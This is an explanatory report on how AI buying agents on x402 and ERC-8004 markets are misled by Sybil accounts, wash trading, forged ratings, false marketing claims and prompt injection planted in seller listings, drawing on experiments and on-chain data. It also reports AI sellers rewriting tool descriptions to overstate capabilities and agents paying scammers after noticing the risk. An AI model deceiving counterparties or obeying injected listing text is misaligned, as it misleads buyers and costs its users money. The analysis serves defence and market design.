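# How AI agents in markets are deceived about the parties they deal with

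## How do AI agents find, judge and pay strangers?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, and some agents now buy things. A company gives the agent a task and a budget, and the agent chooses a seller and pays it without a person approving the purchase. The goods are mostly digital and cheap, such as data, calls to other programs, or computing time. The counterparty, or other side of the transaction, is often software too, and the agent may never have dealt with it before.

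How much protection the agent has depends on where it shops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments, where agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In an open environment nobody vets the sellers, so the buyer must judge from public traces whether a seller is what it appears to be. The seller has an incentive to make those traces look good.

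### One purchase, from search to settlement

An agent that plans deliveries and needs a weather forecast for one city might start with a catalogue such as the Bazaar, run by the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Bazaar lists services that accept x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a single web request. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the Bazaar as the standard way for agents to find sellers.

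According to Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*, the company's payment service automatically lists a seller's endpoint (a web address that answers requests) the first time the service completes a payment to it, provided the seller has attached a description in the right format. Coinbase sets no condition there on who makes that payment, so the seller can make it. An endpoint that has had customers drops out of the results if it goes 30 days without one.

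Coinbase orders the results partly by how well a listing fits the query and partly by a quality score, which it recomputes every six hours. The score depends on the number of distinct buyers, the number of payments, the time since the last use, and the completeness of the seller's own description. Binance, a rival exchange, also uses four signals to rank listings in its catalogue, *B402 Bazaar*. One of them is how well the query matches the text the seller wrote.

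The agent gets back at most 20 entries. A sample entry in Coinbase's *Search x402 resources* is for a weather service. It gives the seller's one-line description of itself ("Real-time weather forecast data"), an address to pay, and a price of 1,000,000 units, which is one dollar if the token is USDC, since USDC divides into millionths of a dollar. Under the heading "quality", it also lists 42 calls from 15 unique payers in the last 30 days, figures that look like evidence of other customers. Coinbase's *Discover services (Bazaar)* confirms that every search result carries these figures.

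The agent picks this seller and requests the forecast. The server refuses with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which gives the protocol its name. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the refusal includes the price, the token the seller accepts, the blockchain network and the seller's address. An address is an account on a blockchain. Anyone can generate one instantly and for free, and nothing in it identifies its owner. The token is usually a stablecoin, whose issuer keeps its value level with a currency. USDC, for example, tracks the dollar.

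The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount to that address, and repeats its request with the signature attached. The server forwards the signature to a facilitator, the service that submits x402 payments to the blockchain, and the facilitator checks it against the terms. If it matches, the server does the work (here, looks up the forecast) and asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator then writes the transfer to the blockchain, so the agent does not send the money itself. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026), a security analysis of working facilitators, reports that the facilitator also pays the network fee for adding an entry to the blockchain (often called gas) and returns a transaction number to the server as a receipt. A completed payment recorded in this way is called a settlement. Coinbase lists nine steps in this process, and the server hands over the forecast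 only in the last.

Coinbase explains that the facilitator does not hold the money and that it covers the network fee, so neither buyer nor seller needs to own the blockchain's native currency. Coinbase processes the first 1,000 transactions a month for free and charges $0.001 for each one after that. The security analysis found that deployed x402 systems often break basic rules for verifying and settling payments, so this step can fail too. Even a facilitator that works correctly checks only the payment, not whether the forecast is any good or exists at all.

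A buyer has little recourse after an x402 payment settles. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for refundable payments, explains that a fixed-price x402 payment cannot be reversed, and that x402 has no hold that expires and leaves the money with the buyer if the seller fails to deliver. A refund is a separate payment that the seller may or may not make. x402 also has a scheme in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller charges for actual use, and another in which the buyer deposits a sum once and signs a voucher for each request. Both still rely on the buyer's signature and the seller's own accounts. Card networks can reverse a charge weeks later, which does a lot to protect careless buyers, but an agent paying through x402 has to make its checks before it signs.

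The blockchain's public record of the purchase contains the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, and the facilitator's address as the sender of the transaction. It doesn't include the request or the answer, which travelled over the ordinary web. It also has no field identifying the operator, whom Ling and colleagues distinguish from the payer. The operator is the business or person in control, and may run many paying and receiving addresses at once.

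### The three registries of ERC-8004

x402 moves money to a seller that the agent has already chosen. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide from the blockchain company Alchemy, makes the same observation about the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another: they all presuppose the choice. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard meant to inform it. Its proposers, from the Ethereum Foundation, Google, Coinbase and the wallet company MetaMask, published it in August 2025. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, according to Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, and Singh counts more than twenty networks that now carry it. The standard defines three registries, each a program on the blockchain whose entries anyone can read.

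The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token of the same type that people trade as digital art. The token holds a link to a registration file, in which the owner writes the agent's name, what it does, where to reach it, and which methods of establishing trust it supports. The owner can create the token without a link and never add one. The registry also stores a payment address, which it erases when the token passes to a new owner. To change the address, the owner must supply a signature from the new one.

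The reputation registry holds ratings, called feedback records. Each consists of a number, which can be negative and have decimals, and up to two free-text tags for what the number measures (such as "uptime"). The reviewer can add a link to a longer file, which can contain proof of an x402 payment. Xiong and colleagues explain that any address can rate any agent it doesn't own or operate. A reviewer can later revoke a rating, which flags the record without deleting it, and anyone can attach a reply. The registry computes no official score, which Singh traces to an early worry among the standard's developers that a single number would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever defined it.

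The validation registry is for independent checks of the work itself. The agent's owner asks a chosen validator to check a piece of work, and the validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The validator might run the task again, after putting down a deposit that it can lose if it reports dishonestly. It might also rely on hardware that can attest which program ran, or on a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output. This would be the strongest of the three registries, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment on the main networks up to 13 May 2026, and in September Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. Agents that need such checks have to arrange them separately with a provider.

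Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard deliberately excludes payments and penalties for dishonest validators, and it leaves readers of the ratings to judge what they mean. According to its text, cryptography can show that a registration file belongs to a given agent, but it cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. An early draft required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. According to that draft, one party could still inflate a fake agent's reputation through many accounts. The developers have since dropped the authorisation requirement. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, proof that a reviewer ever bought anything remains optional. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation below half a cent on two of the three networks they studied.

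The live counter at ASPERN, a little-known tracker of agent activity, stood at 2,358,039 registrations on or shortly after 30 November 2026. Xiong and colleagues had counted 173,473 on three networks up to the middle of May. Much of the growth is recent. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* put the same counter at 1,684,273 at some point after 28 October, and an earlier ASPERN reading put it at 941,317. The cause of the rise is unclear. Between those two readings, registrations grew by about 743,000, while registrations with a description that ASPERN could read grew by fewer than 3,000. ASPERN's latest figure for distinct owners, 2,064,703, is a count of addresses and doesn't show how many people or companies are behind them. The total is best taken as a count of tokens, which may differ from the number of working agents.

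### Who writes what the agent reads

An agent can collect quite a lot of information from the catalogue, the blockchain and the registries about a seller it has never met. The seller, or someone the seller picked, often wrote that information.

| What the agent can read | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Description, price and sample output in the catalogue | The seller |
| Registration (the token and its file) | Anyone who pays the network fee; the owner fills in the file |
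| Credentials, such as a certificate for a web domain | An outside issuer, if the agent checks with the issuer; otherwise the seller, who merely lists them |
| Number and value of payments | The payer signs each one and the facilitator records it |
| Number of distinct buyers | The catalogue's operator, who counts paying addresses |
| Ratings | Any address except the agent's owner and operators |
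| Validation results | A validator whom the agent's owner names |

The payment figures reliably record transfers, since a facilitator and a blockchain back them. But an agent needs to know how many independent customers found the service worth paying for, and to infer that from the payments it has to assume that fifteen addresses belong to about fifteen customers. The ban on rating one's own agent depends on a similar assumption, because it blocks only the owner's registered addresses and the owner can open another one.

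### Hidden quality and free identities

In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to give what is now economists' standard account of markets in which only the seller knows what is for sale. His account applies to the forecast market, where a good forecast is worth $1.00 to the buyer and costs the seller $0.60 to produce. A worthless one costs nothing, and the buyer cannot tell the two apart until after paying. If half the sellers are good, a random seller's forecast is worth $0.50 on average, so a sensible buyer offers no more than that. The good sellers cannot cover their $0.60 and leave. Only worthless forecasts remain, so the buyer's offer falls to zero and the trade stops, although every honest sale would have produced a gain of $0.40 for the two sides to share. With these numbers, good sellers stay only while they make up at least 60% of the market.

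Ratings are the usual remedy. They let the next buyer learn from past buyers and pay a good seller the full value of the work. They also discourage cheating, because a seller who cheats one customer puts off later ones. Both effects require that ratings come from real customers. Discouraging cheating also requires that a seller cannot escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

Free identities undermine both conditions. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. A computer on a network receives only messages from other parties. It can require each identity to prove that it has a minimum amount of some resource, such as computing power, but a party with a hundred times that minimum can pass the test a hundred times. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible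 except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are distributed among participants. Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs and presents as independent.

Suppose ten honest customers have rated a seller and their average is 20 out of 100. The seller then opens new addresses and gives itself 100 from each. With *m* such ratings, the average becomes (200 + 100*m*) / (10 + *m*), which reaches 90 when *m* is 70. If addresses are free and recording a rating costs a fraction of a cent, all seventy ratings cost less than 70 cents. The seller can also abandon the damaged identity and register a new one, which takes one transaction.

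Blockchains make identities very secure, but only in the sense that nobody can sign for an address without its key. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of the economics of reputation in these markets, distinguishes protocol identity, the account that the software recognises, from economic identity, the party that gains or loses by what the account does. It finds that ERC-8004 supplies only protocol identity on the blockchain. *SoK* makes the same point from an engineering perspective, noting that binding an identity to a key does not limit the influence that someone gains by creating more identities.

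Wash trading, which means paying or trading with oneself to make activity look larger than it is, applies the same trick to payments. The sample entry in Coinbase's catalogue shows 42 calls from 15 payers, at a dollar per call. A seller could fake those figures by opening 15 addresses, putting a few dollars into each, and having them buy the forecast 42 times. The $42 goes to the seller's own address and can be used again. The facilitator covers the network fees, and 42 transactions fall well within Coinbase's free monthly allowance, so the seller pays only the small cost of moving money into the 15 addresses. In return it gets a listing, a higher ranking, and figures that any agent searching for a forecast will read.

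Manufactured activity is the broader term for payments that a party makes so that they will be counted, without demand from anyone else. Its extent is why nobody agrees on the size of this market. Ling and colleagues found $44.1 million in x402 settlements on Base, the blockchain that Coinbase developed, over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They could only estimate that the independent part was between $187,861 and $20.3 million.

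### False statements, false records and changed conduct

A buyer can go wrong about a seller in three ways. They call for different defences, so it is worth keeping them apart.

False statements are the oldest form of deception. The weather seller writes "real-time" in its description but serves yesterday's forecast, or lists a certificate it does not hold. The agent can in principle catch the falsehood by checking the statement against outside evidence, such as confirmation from the certificate's issuer or a sample of the work.

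A seller can create a false record without writing anything untrue. The 42 purchases took place, each with a valid signature, and the blockchain records them correctly, but they give the false impression that customers made them. Ratings from the seller's own spare addresses mislead in the same way. Checking signatures does not reveal this. The agent would have to find out whether the accounts behind the signatures are independent of the seller, which the blockchain does not record.

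The hardest case is when ratings from real, satisfied customers become misleading because the seller starts to cut corners or somebody else takes over. Singh points out that an ERC-8004 identity can be sold like any other token and that the ratings go with it, so a newcomer can buy a clean history. An agent can see such a sale by looking up the token's past owners, which are public. But a seller who keeps the token and switches the service to a cheaper model can leave no trace, and the old ratings remain even though they describe the previous service.

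## Which false claims sway an AI buyer?

False statements are the easiest of these deceptions to study because a researcher can put one in a listing and count how often agents buy from it. False records are harder to test, and researchers know much less about how agents respond to them.

### Invented awards, reviews and scares

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, released by Microsoft in October 2025, in which AI assistants buy for customers and AI service agents sell for businesses. In one version the businesses sell Mexican food, and in another they sell contractors' services. All the customers and businesses are synthetic. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

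Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The assistant doesn't know at first which businesses offer them or at what price. It searches, exchanges messages with businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The researchers score the purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music, so the value is $22. If the customer pays $10 at a restaurant with live music, the utility is $22 − $10 = $12. If the customer pays $9 at one without it, fit is 0 and the utility is −$9.

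When the market presented the three best-matching businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total utility customers could have reached.

The researchers then let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed awards and certificates, such as a listing in the Michelin guide. Others invented reviews and 50,000 satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Two more versions used prompt injection, text disguised as an instruction to the agent. The weaker one told agents to choose the business, and the stronger one added an invented emergency at its rivals. A control version kept an honest description. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the deceptive business.

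Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well. Deceptive businesses usually averaged less than one payment from these two models, although those using the stronger injection averaged 1.6 from Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o was much more susceptible, as were two smaller models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. All three sent more money to businesses that used the ordinary marketing lies, and businesses that injected instructions often received every payment. Invented awards and popularity worked especially well on the two small models. A fourth weak model, Qwen3-14B, paid anyone so rarely that its results are little evidence of whether it resists these tactics.

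These assistants had a checklist that covered items, extras and price, but not awards. An agent that sticks to such a list will ignore all awards, true or false, so the results don't show that stronger models can detect lies. The models are also at least a year old.

### The first offer usually wins

Bansal and colleagues also found that agents favor the first proposal they receive, regardless of what sellers write. Agents accepted it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never took the third. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 both chose the first proposal 100% of the time in some conditions. A seller could therefore win over even the model that best resisted the lies by responding first.

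A dishonest seller can exploit this by replying at once, since it has no stock to check and no real price to work out. It may be paid before the agent compares it with other sellers. The researchers tested speed and lies separately, so how much a seller would gain by combining them is unknown.

When the number of businesses in the search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. The researchers suspect that agents with longer lists get early offers from poorly matched businesses and accept them.

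Operators could remove part of the problem with ordinary software that blocks payment until several offers have arrived. Replying first also matters less in a catalogue like Coinbase's, where sellers post fixed prices in advance and compete through their listings.

### Claims that look like evidence

Experiments from 2026 show more clearly which claims work. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three models to recommend skincare products. When a well-known brand and nine invented ones had identical prices, ratings and ingredients, the models recommended the well-known brand every time. They then added marketing language to an invented brand's description without changing its other details. The table shows how often the models recommended the invented brand with this language, compared with about 4% of the time without it.

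| Claim in the description | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as an invented clinical trial | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Popularity, such as customer testimonials | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% |
| Fear of missing out on a benefit | 0% | 25% | 2% |

Sales pressure had little effect on Claude and Gemini, but all three models often treated an invented trial as evidence. On average, the authority claim had the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount. A more aggressive version of the claim raised GPT-4o-mini's figure to 92.5% but cut Claude's to 8.8%. Claude seems to respond badly to claims that sound too good, which leaves it vulnerable to more restrained lies.

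In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured what such claims are worth to a seller. They showed an agent two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase is the value of the sentence. When GPT-4o was choosing headphones, "A popular choice" was worth 0.7% of the price, and a claim of over 1,000 customers was worth 1.3%. Calling the product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair, and claiming first place and 100,000 customers was worth 21.4%. With Claude Sonnet, the two strongest claims were worth only 1.8% and 8.0%.

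GPT-4o took a claim's relevance into account. A recommendation from "audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine. However, GPT-4o could not check whether the experts existed. The experiment treats its claims as true, so paying something for them isn't necessarily a mistake. The danger is that a seller can easily inflate the number in a claim, for example from 1,000 to 100,000.

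Most of the models in that experiment are old, but newer ones can also give authority too much weight. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that prestigious affiliations on academic papers reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in judging them by as much as 32.5%. Scare claims about rivals still work when they seem to come from other customers. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues measured success rates from 22.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5 to 86.5% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They found that most of the effect disappeared when agents were told to seek independent support first.

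### Agents that notice a problem and pay anyway

Resistance also depends on how an agent acts on its suspicions. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites with working checkouts and sent agents to them on ordinary errands. They tested six models from 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of completing the harmful step, at 11% of attempts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest, at 35%. Agents went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a wallet. This is a problem for purchasing agents because their job is to make payments.

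In 45% of the failures, the agent mentioned a specific risk before it went ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the website said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Agents that continued despite raising a concern usually cited the user's request as their reason. When Wu and colleagues asked the same agents directly whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier.

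When the user's request included a one-sentence warning to check for scams before paying, deception fell by 24 percentage points on the three models that received it. Task completion on legitimate sites fell by 3 points, which seems an acceptable tradeoff. Telling agents that the money was real made almost no difference.

Invented reviews and trust seals did not seem to help the scammers. When the researchers removed them, deception rose by 5 points, although that difference could be due to chance. Agents may have read the fake seals as a warning.

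These figures probably overstate how well the agents avoid scams. Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site displayed a warning sign before the final step, and on about half the sites they had to add it themselves. An agent would have fewer clues to a real fraud that becomes visible only when the goods fail to arrive.

Longer tests also show that models differ in how often they stop before paying a fraudulent supplier. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bought stock from suppliers, some of them fraudulent. All the models approached fraudulent suppliers about as often as chance would predict. Claude Opus 4.7 placed orders after 4.0% of those approaches, compared with 31.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The amounts lost varied greatly between runs because they depended on a handful of orders, so the exact ranking of models deserves little weight.

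### How wording sells a tool

Agents also choose among tools, which are programs they can call to fetch data or carry out a task. As in the forecast purchase, the agent reads short descriptions that the vendors wrote. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) compared two identical tools after adding one sentence to the description of one, saying that it was the most effective and that agents should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

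*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) tested five models and found that the list of inputs a tool asks for had the largest effect on their choices. Descriptions that explained those inputs also helped, while names mattered less. *BiasBusters* (2025) compared choices among equivalent tools and found similar preferences across most of the models, so a vendor that tunes a listing for one model may also be chosen more often by others.

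When the tools are identical, the buyer loses nothing by choosing the one with the boast. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much the buyer loses when the tools differ. They ran ten real tools that offer Amazon data, all from the Apify store, a marketplace for such programs, on 30 products. They asked for 12 facts about each product, such as its price or best-seller rank, which made 360 questions. The best tool could answer 92% of them and four tools could answer none. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each ran in its maker's coding agent and saw only a description of each tool under a random code name.

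When buyers read the vendors' own descriptions, 87 to 89% of their choices were tools that could answer the question. The researchers then let AI sellers rewrite the descriptions over 19 rounds. Sellers running on four of the five models slightly overstated what their tools could do, and buyers did about as well as before. With the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half of what a description promised was missing from the sample output its seller had seen. The sellers also copied one another. The buyers' success rate fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. In a similar market for Instagram data, it fell from 77% to 40%.

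Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are far more capable than the models that failed in Microsoft's market, but they did little better than a coin toss. Once every tool's description promised the same things, the descriptions no longer contained the information the models needed to choose well, and they chose the first tool listed 61 to 79% of the time. Tang and colleagues propose that platforms publish records of what each tool actually returns, which would help if the records are reliable.

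### Altered ratings and review counts

The best evidence on how agents use a platform's own figures comes from an online shop called ACES. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) filled it with real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as toothpaste and office lamps. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy one. The researchers made 500 versions of each category, randomly varying the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because the changes were random, differences in what the agents bought show the effect of each one.

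The researchers summarised the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model in which each listing has a score and its chance of being chosen depends on that score relative to the others. Adding *d* to a listing's score multiplies its odds by *e* to the power *d*. For GPT-4.1, a full star adds 8.3 to the score, so a tenth of a star adds 0.83 and multiplies the odds by 2.3. That would raise a listing's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 20% (odds of 2.3 to 9).

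The next table shows what happens to a listing that starts at 10%. Allouah and colleagues state its figures directly, except those for doubled reviews, which follow from the coefficients they report.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
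| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models gave less weight to signals the seller had paid for and more to those that seemed to come from customers or the platform. That is sensible as long as nobody can fake customer feedback. Similarly, Chu and Hou found that an advantage of 0.075 stars was enough for an unknown brand to beat the famous one half the time. People respond to ratings too, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) suggests that agents may respond more strongly and predictably. However, it compares agents with people in earlier studies, not with shoppers doing the same task.

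Changing the seller's text worked less reliably. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from a few large increases, and in three quarters of cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

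A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Position still had an effect when the agents received a plain list of data, as they would from a catalogue built for software, and telling them to ignore position changed little. In Microsoft's market, however, the order of search results had little effect on the stronger models, perhaps because they talked to businesses before choosing.

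Invented customers could therefore help a seller in Coinbase's catalogue twice, through its position and through the figures beside its listing.

### When there is nothing to notice

An agent that resists a seller's boasts may still be unable to detect a false record. It can discount a boast because the seller wrote it, nobody else confirms it, and the wording may be extravagant. Claude's distrust of aggressive claims shows that a model can use such signs. But a count of 15 payers looks the same whether the payers are customers or the seller's own spare accounts, so even a more capable model cannot tell which they are from the number alone.

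Suppose the forecast market has 100 sellers, and half of them are good. If 40 of the good sellers and 5 of the bad ones can show 15 paying customers, a seller with that record is good with a probability of 40 in 45, or 89%. Now suppose faking the record costs almost nothing and 40 of the bad sellers do it. The probability drops to 40 in 80, the same as if the agent had never checked the record. The agent can correct for this only if it knows how common faking is or can find out who controls the customer accounts.

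ACES comes close to testing a false record, since the researchers altered the ratings and the agents' choices followed them. It shows that forged ratings would sell products, but not whether an agent would catch a forgery, because the agents had no reviewers to look up and no payment history to trace.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested misleading reputations more directly. In its simulated used-car market, one dishonest party ran several of the twelve seller accounts and described poor cars as good ones. Buyers saw each seller's share of positive votes. When a dishonest account's score fell below 0.3, its owner replaced it with a new account that started at 0.8. The buyers were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. When three of the twelve accounts were dishonest, those accounts took less than 5% of the revenue. When nine were dishonest, they took 10 to 17%, and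 buyers made fewer purchases overall.

Those buyers did fairly well, partly because the reputation data was honest. The votes came from agents that had bought the cars, so dishonest accounts' scores sank to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' scores stayed near the maximum. A new account's score of 0.8 was misleading, but sellers could not buy their own cars and vote for themselves. On ERC-8004, a seller can do the equivalent from another address it controls.

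Forged evidence on web pages can sway AI buyers. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) replaced real products with fake ones in the pages that 12 models retrieved before making a recommendation. Altering one page led models to recommend the fake product up to 27% of the time, and replacing the top three results raised the figure to as much as 73.8%. Reasoning before answering did not protect the models, and often led them to make up more signs that the fake product was popular. A second source therefore helps only if the deceiver does not control it too. Free addresses create the same problem for ratings and payments.

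None of these experiments tests the case that matters most on a blockchain, where a registry contains forged ratings or payments and the buyer is able to trace the accounts behind them. Such a test would measure how often the buyer traces the accounts and reaches the right answer. Xiong and colleagues documented manipulated scores in the real ERC-8004 registries but did not examine whether anyone lost money because of them. An agent that is able to investigate may still not do so. When Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites about a suspicious shop, neither model did so in 100 attempts.

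## How much payment activity is manufactured, and how can anyone tell?

How far an agent should trust a listing with 15 payers depends on how often sellers invent their customers. Researchers can study this on blockchains, which record every payment, including those that first funded the customers' wallets.

### 337 wallets and one seller

Ling and colleagues traced where the payers on Base got their money and what the sellers did with it afterwards. The largest recipient in their data is a service called lnpay. Its receiving address, or hub, took 31,551,433 x402 payments from 337 wallets. Those payments were 23% of all x402 payments made during the 280-day study.

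The money went in a circle. One address gave each wallet 40 or 50 USDC. The wallets paid the hub about 1.3 cents at a time, and paid no seller outside the group. The hub took in $415,765 and returned $408,848, or 98.34%, to the address that had funded the wallets. If each wallet received its starting money only once, together they began with less than $17,000, so the same dollars must have circulated many times. The wallets also received $1,261,430 through x402, all but $314 of it from one another.

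All but $6,917 returned to the funder. The hub acquired a record of 31.6 million sales at a cost of about a fiftieth of a cent per payment.

Paying oneself is even simpler. In November 2025, three wallets began sending money to their own addresses. They did this 27,089,029 times before all three stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. Their balances didn't change, since payer and recipient were the same.

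### Who pays and who gains

Each of these payments incurred a network fee, but the facilitators paid it. Ling and colleagues estimated the total from 39 receipts, which showed an average fee of 0.000000846 ether (Ethereum's currency). For 136,708,672 payments that makes about 116 ether, or $355,583 at the prices of the period:

$355,583 / 136,708,672 = $0.0026

That is roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. But the 39 receipts came from a single day in June 2026, when fees were higher than in the busiest months. A better estimate, based on 612 receipts spread over the whole period and all the facilitators, is $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per payment. By either estimate, someone could reproduce the entire payment history of x402 on Base for less than the price of a house in many cities, and facilitators would pay the fees.

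This subsidy shrank on 1 January 2026, when Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging $0.001 per payment. Daily payments on Base fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the data. Some fleets were shutting down in the same month, so Ling and colleagues don't attribute the whole decline to the charge. At that price, lnpay's payments would have cost $31,551, several times what the operator lost by circulating the money. Coinbase's free monthly allowance still covers small-scale faking.

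The most direct reward for manufacturing payments is a better ranking. Besides Coinbase's catalogue, a public index called x402scan ranks services by their number of completed payments. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the stablecoin issuer Circle, points out that a seller can climb any such ranking for the price of network fees.

Token prices give operators another motive to manufacture payments, because several crypto projects cite payment counts when they promote their tokens. The CoinDesk article *Coinbase-backed AI payments protocol wants to fix micropayment* (Reynolds, 2026) compared a market value of about $7 billion for tokens associated with x402 with daily payments of about $28,000. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because $6.3 billion of that value belonged to Chainlink's LINK, an older token with many other uses.

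Some schemes reward people for making payments. x402 activity first surged in October 2025, when people could create units of a new token, PING, by paying through the protocol. Daily payments rose by about 1.46 million. This was not wash trading, because the buyers received tokens, but they wanted something to speculate on rather than a service to use.

Networks and companies also cite payment counts as evidence of adoption, and researchers sometimes accept them. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes x402 as an active payment market based on 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049. The study did not filter out payments between related wallets. It counted 84,314 sellers but only 16,892 buyers, which is a reason to question who the sellers were.

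### A marketplace with 30 puppet customers

Private marketplaces have the same problem. Agoragentic, a small market where agents buy services from one another, published its own account of an attack that began two days after it opened on 28 February 2026.

A seller registered as Revenue Cell 27b3 and listed 15 services at $0.01 per call. In under four hours, 30 buyer accounts made 6,039 calls to these services and none to any other seller's. All the other sellers together had received 242 calls. Eight of the buyer accounts, named BuyerX1 to BuyerX8, had opened within 34 seconds of each other.

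Agoragentic credited the seller with $0.0095 for each call, so the operator lost about $3.02 in commission on the entire scheme. A seller needed only 100 successful calls to reach the "Audited" reputation level, which would cost five cents in commission.

An AI reviewer had approved all 15 services. It had no reason to reject them, since they answered requests correctly and the fake customers had not yet arrived. Agoragentic had also written five fraud detectors, and it believes one of them would have caught the accounts in its first scan, but nobody had scheduled the scan to run. The company presented the inflated number of calls on its homepage as its own success before it found the scheme in an audit of its database. It then suspended the accounts and confiscated the seller's $5 deposit.

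All 30 accounts bought only from the same new seller, which is stronger evidence of manufactured activity than the speed of registration. Agoragentic treats that speed as an obvious giveaway because nobody opens eight accounts by hand in half a minute, but a company deploying eight purchasing agents might open their accounts that quickly.

### Honest agents look suspicious too

Researchers developed the usual tests for wash trading by studying cryptocurrency exchanges, digital art markets, and airdrops, in which a project gives new tokens to its users. Honest participants there were mostly people, so scripted activity stood out. In a market for agents, honest participants are automated too, so automation doesn't distinguish fake activity from real activity.

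| Usual warning sign | Why honest agents show it |
|---|---|
| Frequent payments at regular intervals | Agents work around the clock, often on a schedule |
| Identical or round amounts | A service may charge a fixed $0.001 per request |
| Many wallets with a common funder | A company or wallet provider fills its agents' wallets from one treasury |
| Wallets that start together | A company may deploy a group of agents at once |
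| Wallets that pay only one seller | An agent may have one job that needs one service |

Ling and colleagues explain most of these failures and add that some tests need information that x402 payments don't contain. On an exchange, an investigator can compare a suspicious trade with the market price and other traders' offers, but a one-cent transfer to a data service has no market price or competing offers to compare it with.

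When one address funds several blockchain accounts, that is normally among the strongest signs that one party controls them all. But agents' accounts usually share a funder, because a provider that manages wallets for a thousand customers will top up all of them from its own address. On the blockchain, those customers' wallets look the same as a group of fake accounts.

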